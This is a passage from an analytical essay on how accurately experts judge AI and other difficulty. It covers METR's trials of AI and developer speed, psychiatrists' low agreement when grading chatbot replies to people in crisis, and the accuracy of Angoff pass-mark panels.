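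By the time of the later survey, AI had already passed the test, yet the median estimate was still 0.3%, for a slightly broader kind of disaster. The two surveys had different respondents, which may explain part of the gap. Another possibility is that the earlier experts took such an early success to mean that AI would be advancing much faster than they expected in many other ways. Once a model had passed the test, forecasters could see that this did not necessarily follow, and the score alarmed them less than it had as a hypothetical.

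## Software developers judging how much AI speeds up their own work

In 2025 METR ran a randomised controlled trial of how AI affected software developers' speed and compared the result with what the developers believed. AI made them slower, but after the trial they still thought it had made them faster. They had seemed better placed to judge AI's effect than the virologists, who had to predict how much it would help strangers, because the developers knew the work and had watched the AI do part of it.

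### The trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) studied 16 developers of large open-source projects. The developers had worked on these projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each one would take with AI and without it. Each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. On the 136 tasks that allowed it, developers could use any AI tool they liked, or none, and they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They did the other 110 without AI. The tasks took two hours on average.

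The tasks that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder. Developers had expected them to take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others. Becker and colleagues therefore fitted a model that takes difficulty into account:

log *T* = α + β*A* + δ log *F* + ε

Here *T* is the time a task took, *A* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, *F* is the developer's own forecast of the time without AI, and ε is random variation. The proportional change in time due to AI is *e*^β − 1 = 0.19, a 19% increase. The raw averages differed by 34%.

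| | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%) |

In METR's trial, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it, but the developers believed it took 80. The economists and machine-learning experts who forecast the result were even further off, although they had read a detailed description of the trial and METR had offered to pay them more for accurate forecasts. The machine-learning experts knew more about AI, but their forecasts were not noticeably more accurate than the economists'.

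### What the developers judged well

The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take longest. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it, where 1 would be a perfect linear match.

The developers also had some idea of where AI would help most. Becker and colleagues found no slowdown on tasks where the developer had forecast that AI would cut the time by a third or more, and the slowdown grew as the forecast saving shrank. Like the mathematicians who judged which problems AI would solve first, the developers seem to have been better at ranking tasks than at predicting how well AI would do on them. This evidence is only suggestive, because the trial had too few tasks at each level of forecast saving to compare the levels reliably.

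The developers also reported accurately how long they had worked. For tasks with screen recordings, the slowdown was 24% when calculated from their reported times and 25% when calculated from the length of the recordings. Their mistake was in judging how long the tasks would have taken without AI.

### Why doing the work did not correct them

A developer who finishes a task with AI can't see how long it would have taken without AI. Repeating the task without AI wouldn't show this, because the developer now knows the solution. If a task took 119 minutes with AI and would have taken 100 without it, a developer who thinks AI cut the time by 20% is implicitly estimating that it would have taken about 149 minutes without AI.

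Comparing different tasks doesn't help much either, because they vary so much in length. The average developer in the trial did eight or nine tasks with AI and about seven without. Developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take without AI averaged about 110 minutes, with a standard deviation of about 70. If actual times varied as much, the difference between one developer's two averages would have a standard error of about 36 minutes, while a 19% slowdown adds only about 21 minutes. Even with data from all 246 tasks and a correction for their difficulty, METR could only just distinguish the slowdown from no effect.

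When a test shows that their code doesn't work, developers get the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for good intuition, but they get no such feedback on how much time AI saved them. Years of experience can therefore make someone a very good programmer without making them good at judging how much AI helps them.

The missing comparison explains why the developers kept their belief, but not why it was too optimistic rather than too pessimistic. They may have mistaken ease for speed. When they could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing instructions for the AI, waiting, reviewing its output or doing nothing. If writing code feels more like work than these other activities, a task that takes longer but involves less coding may seem shorter. The evidence for this is mixed. One developer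 said that working with AI "felt like less effort", but another noticed no difference.

The optimism may also have contributed to the slowdown. Using AI was optional, so a developer who cared only about speed would have stopped using it if they had known it was slowing them down.

The small change from 24% to 20% is poor evidence that the developers learned anything. The first figure combines forecasts for individual tasks, while the second comes from an exit survey that asked each developer for a single number covering the whole study.

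### Small sample, old tools and little practice

Sixteen developers is a very small sample. Becker and colleagues defend their finding by saying that other ways of estimating the effect gave similar results and that AI slowed down three-quarters of the developers. But the interval for the slowdown nearly reaches zero, and it widens somewhat if the calculation treats the developers as a random sample, so AI may not have slowed them down at all.

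The study gives much stronger evidence that developers misjudged their speedup than that AI slowed them down. Even if the true slowdown was only 2%, their estimate after the study was wrong by 22 percentage points. METR (2025), in an article on how it presented the results, also calls "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" the much more robust conclusion. It considered leading with that conclusion but decided this would not do justice to the measured slowdown.

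Another objection is that the developers had too little practice with the tools. Nearly all had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, but only 44% had used Cursor before. METR gave them basic training. Developers who had already used Cursor were slowed down about as much as the rest, and leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI made little difference to the measured slowdown.

Only one developer appeared to have more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, and AI made that person about 25% faster. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. AI had slowed this developer down, and including their tasks reduces the estimated speedup for the most experienced users to roughly zero. Two developers are too few to show whether long practice helps. During the trial, developers each spent around 20 hours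 on tasks that allowed AI, but their average estimate of its benefit hardly changed.

METR also paid the developers $150 an hour, which gave them no financial reason to hurry. Hourly pay would bias the comparison only if it slowed them down more when they could use AI than when they couldn't, for instance because they were happy to wait for the AI's output. Becker and colleagues considered paying a bonus for each finished task but feared that developers would split up their tasks or lower their standards.

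Critics are right that the productivity figure reflects old tools and an unusual setting, and Becker and colleagues largely agree. They expected more reliable AI to speed up the same developers, and thought AI might already help a lot with new projects or unfamiliar code. In the trial, the slowdown was larger on tasks the developers knew well. AI has little to offer someone who already knows what to change, and it lacks the unwritten knowledge that developers build up over years on a project. These limits help explain why AI slowed the developers down, but they don't explain why the developers failed to notice the slowdown.

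### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the returning developers' time by 18% (interval −38% to +9%) and the new developers' time by 4% (interval −15% to +9%). Both intervals include a possible slowdown.

METR considers these data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take them 20. Lower pay, now $50 an hour, probably also made people choosier. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made it hard to tell how long a task had taken.

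METR thinks the trial probably understates the time AI saves. Suppose the new developers held back one task in five, and AI would have halved the time on those tasks. If all tasks are equally long, AI would cut the total time by 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 13%, instead of 4%.

This argument relies on developers' expectations, which were badly wrong on average in the first trial. But it only requires developers to know roughly which tasks AI helps with most, and the first trial suggests they do. So METR is probably right about the direction of the bias, though nobody can tell how large it is.

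The 19% slowdown is now out of date as a measure of how AI affects developers' speed. The 39-point gap between what developers believed and what METR measured is the relevant result for judging experts. Better tools could close that gap without improving anyone's judgement. If AI now saves developers 20% of their time, someone who has believed this since early 2025 is now right only because the tools improved.

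But developers' estimates of how much AI speeds them up have risen too. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers and researchers, and the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

Part of the high figure may also come from asking about speed rather than value. A researcher who uses AI to make a chart in one hour instead of three can truthfully report a threefold speedup, even if the chart has little value. When METR asked how much more valuable respondents' work had become, the medians were only 1.4 to 2 times. The original trial may have had a milder form of this problem. Developers chose their tasks before they knew whether they could use AI, but METR thinks the prospect of using it may still have influenced their choices.

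METR's own staff reported the smallest increases in value of any group. METR tentatively suggests that they lowered their estimates because they knew about the earlier trial. Nobody measured their actual gains, so these estimates may still be too high, or they may now be too low.

### Other comparisons of belief and measurement

METR knows of no other field experiment that measured developers' productivity and asked the same people about it in the same terms. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, provides a looser comparison. The highest estimates of AI's effect in the review are self-reported and the lowest are independently measured, with about 70 percentage points between the extremes. The studies involve different people and different work, so biased self-reports may not account for the whole difference.

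Computer logs can be misleading too. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82% of the developers surveyed said AI had made them more productive, and logs showed that the number of characters typed was rising much faster among AI users than among non-users. But developers can also type more because they have more AI-generated code to fix.

By contrast, developers in an earlier experiment appeared to underestimate how much AI sped them up. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that freelancers completed a standard programming task 56% faster with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, but on average they estimated the gain at about 35%. The task was to write a very basic web server, which suited AI much better than repairing a huge old project. The interval for the measured gain was 21% to 89%, so the freelancers may have been about right. Still, the estimates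 in the two trials were far closer together than the measured effects, as one would expect if developers mostly report a general impression of how useful AI is.

The largest later study that compared beliefs with measured times used members of the public and much simpler tasks, such as adding two numbers or summarising a short text. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, asked 600 people to predict how long such tasks would take and timed 1,001 people doing them, after deciding by chance who would use AI:

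| | Predicted time | Actual time |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Working with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved by AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted quite well how long they would take alone, but they expected working with AI to take half as long as it did. They seem to have overlooked the time it takes to write a request and read the reply. They were much less optimistic when they imagined help from a highly intelligent person. Participants who used AI reported less effort but saved little or no time, which fits the idea that people mistake ease for speed. However, in two related experiments where people could choose whether to use AI, those who used it reported slightly more effort.

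Yu and colleagues also tested whether using AI corrects the belief. They assigned people to do two tasks either alone or with AI, and then let them choose how to do two easy ones. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. They were also less likely to agree that working alone was faster, although people who chose AI took about seven seconds longer. As in METR's trial, nobody saw how long the same task took both with and without AI. The experiment included only four short tasks, so it can't show how months of professional use would affect the belief.

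## Psychiatrists grading AI replies to people in crisis

METR could show that developers misjudged their speed because it had timed them. When an AI system replies to someone who is thinking about suicide, there is usually nothing comparable to measure, so test makers ask clinicians to grade the reply. Developers also use human grades to train models and the filters that block unsafe content. OpenAI has reported that roughly 1.2 million people a week tell ChatGPT about a suicide plan or intent (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*).

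Without outcome data, the main evidence of how good these grades are is whether clinicians agree with one another. In one detailed study, three psychiatrists agreed poorly, and interviews with them suggest why.

### The study

For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 messages like those someone with a mental health problem might send to a chatbot. The messages covered ten risks, such as a reply that supports suicidal thoughts or goes along with a delusion. They also varied in how severe the problem was and how openly the person described it. One heavy drinker mentions only that his after-work routine has become more elaborate, while another says outright that he is drinking far more than he ever did. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered every message, producing 360 replies.

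The three psychiatrists had four to 13 years of clinical experience. They first spent 90 minutes going through the scoring rubric, grading practice examples and discussing their differences. Each then graded all 360 replies on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written each one.

| Factor | ICC, one rater | Alpha | Mean, rater A | Mean, rater B | Mean, rater C |
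|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical advice and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
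| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |
| All factors pooled | 0.269 | 0.147 | 4.19 | 3.76 | 3.64 |

Jafari and colleagues use a guideline under which an ICC below 0.40 is poor, and every factor's ICC is below 0.40. The pooled ICC means that only about 27% of the variation in scores came from real differences between the replies.

The disagreement looks milder when measured in points. Jafari and colleagues also calculated how far, on average, the three scores for a reply were from their mean, which is 0.44 for scores of 4, 4 and 3. This deviation averaged between 0.46 and 0.60 for each of the ten risks, so in a typical disagreement, one psychiatrist's score was about a point away from the other two. The ICC is low partly because most of the replies were decent and differed little in quality, so small disagreements made up much of the variation in scores. If the panel had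 also graded some dreadful replies, the ICC would probably have been higher, even with the same grading standards. But the low ICC is the relevant figure for a test maker who wants to compare good models, because that requires telling decent replies apart.

Jafari and colleagues write that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In their figures, however, replies that might reinforce hallucinations had the highest deviation, at 0.602, ahead of suicidal thoughts at 0.598 and self-harm at 0.566. With only 36 replies per risk, a gap of 0.004 is meaningless, so suicide is at best tied for first. The individual replies support the claim better, because the six that divided the panel most all concerned suicide or self-harm. Replies about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) divided it least, at 0.461. The difference between suicide and ADHD has a p-value of 0.022,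 but this understates how easily the gap could arise by chance, because the comparison is between one of the highest of ten risks and the lowest.

### Why the score for boundaries is negative

The boundaries factor covers whether a reply is clear about what an AI can't do and recommends professional help when needed. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies (92%), while rater A gave 3s, 4s and 5s. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that A rated 4.

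Alpha compares the disagreement about each reply with the disagreement between scores drawn at random from the whole pile. Suppose that A and B give every reply a 4 and C gives every reply a 2. Two of the three pairs of raters then differ on every reply, so the observed disagreement is 2/3. In the whole pile, two-thirds of the scores are 4s and one-third are 2s, so two random scores differ with probability 2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9. Alpha is

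1 − (2/3) / (4/9) = −0.5

The random draws differ less often because they sometimes include two scores from the same rater, and each rater always gives the same score. The real psychiatrists varied their scores more than this, and their alpha was −0.203.

Alpha can be negative, or "worse than chance", even when raters don't rank the replies in opposite orders. In the example, nobody ranks the replies at all. The ICC for boundaries is tiny but positive, so on average the psychiatrists ranked the replies very slightly alike. They differed mainly in how high a score an ordinary reply deserved.

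### Three standards

After the grading, Jafari and colleagues interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes about how they had reached their scores.

Expert A put safety first and began by asking whether a reply could hurt someone. A reply that did no harm generally passed, even if it did little good. Expert A was satisfied with a reply's boundaries if it suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

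Expert B cared most about engagement. B said a reply can be perfectly safe but "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat" and never tries again. B gave the most weight to empathy and practical advice because these determine whether someone seeks help.

Expert C emphasised cultural context because advice that suits one community may be completely wrong for another. A chatbot also lacks information about how isolated a user is or whom they could turn to. C concluded that replies should include an explicit reminder that they come from an AI and not a professional, and was surprised that so few had one.

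These standards explain how A could give a reply a 4 and C could give the same reply a 2. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is principled, not measurement error. They doubt that more training would remove it, because one of the experts would have to abandon a defensible clinical philosophy. If long discussions did bring the scores together, they argue, the experts might only have learned to conform.

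### Is it principle or error?

There is a strong case that the disagreement about boundaries comes from principle, since a psychiatrist who gives 92% of replies the same score and can explain why is not being careless. But the rubric probably widened the disagreement. It defines a 2 as a reply with no disclaimer that oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans, and a 4 as one that states its role clearly and recommends professional care when warranted. A reply that has no disclaimer but sensibly suggests seeing a doctor fits half of each description. C seems to have scored such replies on the missing disclaimer, and A on the sensible suggestion. If they had scored separately whether a reply disclosed that it came from an AI and whether it overstepped, they might have agreed on both, while still disagreeing about how much a disclaimer matters.

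The evidence from the harm factors is weaker, because the paper describes the scale in two ways. According to the rubric, a 5 means no foreseeable harm. Jafari and colleagues, however, interpret C's high scores as meaning more harm, and conclude that C found the replies both more dangerous and less helpful than the others did. The rubric must be right, because otherwise C's average of 4.78 for likelihood would mean that C thought nearly every reply was almost certain to cause harm. C actually saw the least harm of the three, and was strict mainly about empathy and boundaries. That view can still be coherent, since a reply may do no harm and yet offer too little.

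A, the expert who put safety first, was also less strict about harm than B, who gave lower scores on both harm factors. Perhaps B counted a cold reply as harmful because it might drive the person away. But if a label such as "safety-first" is compatible with both stricter and more lenient harm scores, it explains less than it seems to.

B's scores for empathy and boundaries also correlated at 0.90, although the rubric defines the two quite differently. B may have formed one general impression of each reply and based both scores on it. Jafari and colleagues suspect something similar about severity and likelihood of harm, whose scores correlated at 0.91 across the panel. Some of the apparent disagreement about boundaries may therefore have been about how good the reply seemed overall.

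The psychiatrists were interviewed after the grading, so they may have given reasons they worked out only later. The study also can't show how consistent each psychiatrist was, because nobody graded a reply twice. This kind of inconsistency can be large in other fields. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists diagnosed the same breast biopsies twice and, for a borderline type of abnormal cell growth, repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If the psychiatrists were even half as inconsistent, some of the disagreement on the other factors would be ordinary error. C's scores for boundaries are the exception, because they hardly varied.

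Three raters are also too few to distinguish the influence of a school of thought from personal habit. C was the only rater with a cultural orientation, and other psychiatrists who share it might not insist on disclaimers. Jafari and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They call their result an "existence proof" that such disagreement can happen, and say that other panels must repeat the study before anyone draws broader conclusions.

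Even a principled standard can be mistaken, because all three standards depend on predictions about what users will do. B expects a cold reply to make people leave, while C expects users to misjudge a chatbot that doesn't remind them what it is. Researchers could test both predictions by randomly assigning some users to see reminders and recording who stayed in the conversation, who sought help and who came to rely on the chatbot too heavily. This would be difficult and slow, because the effects may take months or years to appear, as the psychiatrists pointed out. If reminders drove away many people in crisis and prevented very little overreliance, C might well change standards without giving up any principle. If reminders prevented some overreliance but also drove some people away, the experts might still disagree about which harm matters more, and no experiment could settle that. The study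 recorded no patient outcomes, so it can't show how much of the experts' disagreement is about which harm matters more and how much is about what users will do.

### What more psychiatrists would add

When graders disagree, test makers commonly average their scores. Suppose that each score is the reply's real quality plus an error that is independent from one rater to the next. If the ICC for one rater is *r*, real quality accounts for a share *r* of the variation and error for 1 − *r*. Averaging *k* raters leaves the first part unchanged and divides the second by *k*, so the ICC of the average is

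*r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*) = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With a pooled ICC of 0.269 and three raters, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.807/1.538, or 0.525, matching the value Jafari and colleagues report for the panel's average. Reaching 0.75, which counts as excellent under their guideline, would take nine psychiatrists for the pooled ratings, 14 for severity of harm and 32 for boundaries.

The pooled figure is probably too favourable. It mixes all eight factors, so it rises when the psychiatrists agree that replies in general do better on, say, harm than on boundaries. That agreement doesn't help anyone decide which of two replies is better. The average of the eight separate ICCs is about 0.21, which would require 12 psychiatrists.

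A panel of 32 would produce a stable average for boundaries, meaning that another 32 psychiatrists recruited in the same way would produce a similar one. But the formula treats a difference in standards as random error. Suppose half of all psychiatrists share A's standard and half share C's, and they grade a reply that recommends seeing a doctor but has no disclaimer. Half give it a 4 and half give it a 2, so the average approaches 3 as the panel grows. In the rubric, a 3 describes a reply with a partial disclaimer that is still a little too directive, which doesn't fit this reply because it has no disclaimer and isn't too directive.

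The average also depends on whom the organisers recruit. If 80% of the panel shared C's standard, the same reply would score 2.4. A larger panel gives a more precise estimate of the recruited group's average opinion, but it doesn't correct mistakes the group shares, such as an error that all the anatomists on a panel had learned.

How a developer uses the average also determines, often unintentionally, how much each standard counts. Because C gave nearly every reply a 2 on boundaries, C's scores lower all the averages by a similar amount and hardly affect which reply scores higher. A developer who trains a model to prefer the higher-scoring of two replies would therefore mostly be following A and B. But if the developer requires an average of 3.5 to pass, a reply with scores of 4, 4 and 2 averages 3.33 and fails because of C's score.

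### Other panels

Several other panels appear to have agreed much better, but some reported raw percentages, which don't correct for agreement by chance. In *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support*, Rahman, Badawi and colleagues (2026) had three clinicians score 267 AI replies from 1 to 5 on seven dimensions. They report that all three clinicians agreed 96% of the time, and almost 99% of the time on safety.

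These figures come from reducing the scale to two categories, with 1 and 2 counted as inadequate and 3 to 5 as adequate, so a 3 and a 5 count as agreement. Nearly all the replies were good, averaging 4.69 from the clinician who did the main evaluation. If each clinician had marked a random 1.4% of the scores inadequate, all three would still have agreed about 96% of the time. Rahman and colleagues also report that at least two of the three agreed in every case, but this is always true with three raters and two categories.

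The dispute over boundaries in Jafari's panel would still have been visible if the scores had been sorted into the same two categories. C gave 92% of the replies a 2, which would have counted as inadequate, while all of A's scores would have counted as adequate. So the clinicians in Rahman's study probably did not differ as sharply on any dimension as A and C did on boundaries, although their agreement may still have been modest after correcting for chance.

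In *MHSafeEval* (2026), two experts and an AI judge decided whether the counsellor's side of 100 dialogues was harmful. The AI judge matched the experts' verdicts 78% to 87% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39.

HealthBench, a medical benchmark, has a much larger set of expert grades. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, who decided whether an AI reply met a stated criterion. In nearly all cases two physicians judged the same reply, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases overall. The physicians said yes 77% of the time, so two people answering at random at that rate would disagree in 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35.4% of cases. Chance-corrected agreement is therefore about 1 − 0.225/0.354 = 0.36. This is higher than alpha for any factor in Jafari's study but still low, and part of the agreement arises only because some criteria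 are easier to meet than others.

The physicians disagreed with one another for different reasons than the psychiatrists did. Differences in the physicians' overall strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. Either no physician was an equivalent of C, or too few were to matter. This may be because the physicians had a narrower task. Deciding whether a reply recommends emergency care leaves less room for a personal philosophy than scoring its boundaries from 1 to 5, as the psychiatrists did.

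Borgohain and Mariathas also found that physicians disagreed more often when information was missing than when the medicine was uncertain. They split in 28.0% of cases where the user's message was ambiguous or left out relevant facts. They split in 13.4% of cases where the message was clear but medicine had no settled answer, almost the same as in cases with no uncertainty (13.2%). This fits a remark by Expert B, who had to imagine the person receiving each reply and suspected that the other psychiatrists were imagining someone else. Test makers could reduce this disagreement by saying more about the person in each case, but the gain would probably be small because the kind of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

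In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three raters independently assigned the people who wrote 20 online posts to one of four levels of suicide risk. Each pair of raters agreed closely, with a kappa between 0.94 and 0.96, though the version of kappa used penalises near misses only lightly. Twenty posts are very few, but the result suggests that the psychiatrists disagreed more about what an AI should say than about how much danger the user was in. The raters' agreement doesn't show that they judged the danger correctly. Jafari and colleagues cite a review of many studies in which clinicians' predictions of suicide risk were only slightly better than chance.

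The study by Bentley and colleagues is the best comparison because it also used alpha and assessed the quality of AI replies. Six clinicians graded 90 conversations between chatbots and AI-generated users, some of whom were at risk of suicide. Each conversation had three graders, who scored it on five dimensions, including whether the chatbot noticed the risk and whether it guided the user to human help. Alpha was 0.77 (95% interval 0.71 to 0.82), compared with 0.147 in Jafari's study.

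Bentley and colleagues gave their clinicians much more guidance. The clinicians were trained beforehand, used a form with 30 specific items to reach each grade, and received feedback after every 30 conversations. The conversations also varied more in quality, which makes a high alpha easier to reach. About 24% of the grades were in the worst category and 31% in the best. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the mental health company that ran the study, so they may have shared its habits and attitude to risk. Even so, when two clinicians gave different grades, the most common combination was "best practice" from one and "high potential for harm" from the other.

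The rubric had also settled the question that divided A and C, by classing a chatbot's failure to remind the user that it is an AI as less than ideal but unlikely to cause direct harm. A clinician with C's views could apply this rule as consistently as one with A's. The agreement shows that clinicians can follow a detailed rubric, but the people who wrote it had already decided how to treat disclaimers. They had consulted clinicians, researchers, AI developers and people who had experienced suicidal thoughts, which is a reasonable way to choose a rule. Nobody has yet checked whether chatbots that score well on the rubric help real users more.

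To keep the standards visible, Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their approach before they start grading, then publishing the scores separately for each approach. This would also test their explanation. If the stated approaches predicted how new psychiatrists would grade replies they had not yet seen, that would be much stronger evidence of principled disagreement than three interviews held after the grading.

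## Training and familiarity: examination panels and moral philosophers

The clinicians who graded chatbots for Spring Health agreed well with each other after training, but the study had no outcomes to show whether they were accurate. Examination boards have better evidence because they ask subject experts to judge how hard each question is, and candidates' results then show how hard it was.

Many moral philosophers have known the same few imaginary cases for years, so researchers can test whether this familiarity keeps irrelevant factors, such as the order in which the cases appear, from affecting their judgement.

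### How a panel sets a pass mark

Many professional examinations use the Angoff method, which William Angoff described in 1971. Each judge on a panel imagines borderline candidates, who know just enough to pass, and estimates what share of them would answer each question correctly. A judge's estimates add up to the score they expect from a borderline candidate, and the average of these scores across the panel becomes the recommended pass mark. In many versions, the judges then discuss the questions, see how real candidates did and revise their estimates.

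Suppose a judge makes these estimates for a test with three questions:

| | Judge's estimate | Actual share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Question 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Question 3 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Total | 1.80 | 1.80 |

The estimates have the right total and the right order, and they even correlate perfectly with the results. But they differ by only 20 percentage points from the easiest question to the hardest, while the real figures differ by 60. Bramley (2020), in *Comparing small-sample equating with Angoff judgement for linking cut-scores on two tests*, cites old and new evidence that experts tend to make this mistake, overestimating the difficulty of easy questions and underestimating the difficulty of hard ones.

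The judge's errors cancel out here only because the test has an easy question to balance the hard one. If all three questions were like the third, the judge would expect a borderline candidate to score 1.50, but the real average would be 0.90. On a test made up of hard cases, a judge with this habit would be too optimistic about people's results on nearly every question.

Some narrowing is sensible, however, because a judge who can't tell exactly how hard a question is will make smaller errors on average by staying near the middle. If the correlation between estimates and results is *r*, the estimates with the smallest squared error have a spread only *r* times as wide as that of the results. This doesn't justify the narrowing by the judge in the example, who ranked the questions perfectly. Bramley mentions a proposal to stretch estimates back to the right scale, which assumes that judges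 are correct on average about questions that half the candidates get right. He finds the assumption fairly plausible but wants evidence for it.

### How well the estimates track real difficulty

Bramley takes 0.6 as representative of the correlations between judged and actual difficulty in published studies of the Angoff method, though one study he cites found only 0.39 to 0.49. Predicting difficulty from judgements that correlate with it at *r* gives a typical error √(1 − *r*²) times as large as predicting the average difficulty for every question. With *r* = 0.6 this is 0.8, so using the judgements reduces the error by a fifth.

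Ranking questions might be easier than estimating percentages. Benton (2020), in *How useful is comparative judgement of item difficulty for standard maintaining?*, examined six mathematics papers from the GCSE, an exam that English pupils usually take at 16. Judges had compared the questions with one another, and a statistical model had combined their comparisons into a difficulty scale. The scale's correlations with pupils' results ranged from 0.26 to 0.57. Predictions from the scale were typically about 20 percentage points off, compared with about 23 for guessing the paper's average every time.

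Benton also calculated that a single pupil's marks were in most cases about as informative as the judges' scale, and that the marks of five pupils were almost certain to be more informative.

He warns against relying on correlations alone, because they rise when the questions differ more in difficulty. Adding a few single-digit addition questions to an exam paper would raise the correlation, since anyone can see that they are easy. This may help explain why Evan Chen's ratings of competition problems, which covered everything from the AIME to the hardest Olympiad problems, seemed to predict AI results so well.

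Knowing the candidates doesn't solve the problem either. Impara and Plake (1998), in *Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty*, had 26 teachers predict how their own pupils, 724 in all, would do on a 50-question science test. The teachers' accuracy was not high, and they did worse for borderline pupils than for the whole group, which matters because the Angoff method relies on estimates for borderline pupils.

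Subject knowledge does help. Maurer and colleagues (1991) found that expert judges' estimates were more accurate and more reliable than those of non-experts. But knowledge may also mislead judges. Margolis, Clauser and colleagues (2015) had judges answer 45 questions before estimating how candidates would do, and the judges gave lower estimates for the questions they had got wrong themselves. One possible explanation is that people find it hard to imagine not knowing something they know, which may also be why virologists overrated novices. It is equally possible that the judges had got the harder questions wrong and were right to give them lower estimates.

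Bramley simulated judges for a 60-mark test built from real exam data to see what a correlation of 0.6 means for a pass mark. At that correlation, the pass mark was within one mark of the correct one about half the time and at least three marks off about a quarter of the time. With a correlation of 0.9, it was within one mark in 75% to 80% of cases. Real panels may do worse, because Bramley assumed that the judges had the overall level and the spread of difficulty right.

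Judges can disagree widely about where to set a pass mark. In Kassab, Shadan and colleagues (2026), *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*, ten teachers at a medical school judged the same 120 questions. The strictest judge's estimates implied a pass mark of 81%, and the most lenient judge's implied 59%. A student who scored 70% would have passed by seven judges' standards and failed by the other three's.

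### What training and discussion add

Those ten teachers had all attended two one-hour training sessions, where they learned how to picture a borderline student, practised on five questions and reviewed the differences between their estimates. They also knew the students and the curriculum, and saw the class's past grades. Even so, the correlation between their average estimates and the students' results was 0.437. Kassab and colleagues had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may still have helped.

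They gave the same materials to five AI models, whose average estimates correlated with the results at 0.552. They did not test whether the models were really better, and the published figures suggest that a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in five. The two sets of estimates correlated with each other at only about 0.27, according to the same figures, so teachers and models made largely different mistakes. Putting both on the same scale and averaging them would give a correlation with real difficulty of

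(0.437 + 0.552) / √(2 + 2 × 0.27) ≈ 0.62

This is higher than either group achieved alone, for the same reason that eight chemists answered questions better together than separately.

Practice and discussion seem to bring judges' estimates closer together. In *Using the Angoff method to set a standard on mock exams*, a panel judged two mock exams for Korean nurses. On the first exam, the estimates for 36 questions had a standard deviation of more than 20 points. After the panel had practised and discussed its judgements, this was true of only three questions on the second exam. But the second exam may simply have been easier to judge.

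Novaković (2008), in *The influence of performance data on awarders' estimates in Angoff awarding meetings*, tried to separate the effect of discussion from that of seeing real results. Working at home, seven experts in fitness teaching estimated the difficulty of two tests, then attended a meeting about each. At the first meeting they only discussed the questions. At the second, an hour later, they also saw what share of all candidates had answered each question correctly. Novaković then compared their estimates with the results of candidates whose scores were close to the pass mark.

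| | Discussion only | Discussion and real results |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with real difficulty, before | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Correlation with real difficulty, after | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| Estimates changed, average per judge | 5.1 of 27 | 11.3 of 28 |
| Recommended pass mark, before | 21 | 20 |
| Recommended pass mark, after | 21 | 19 |
| Average score of borderline candidates | 17.9 | 17.6 |

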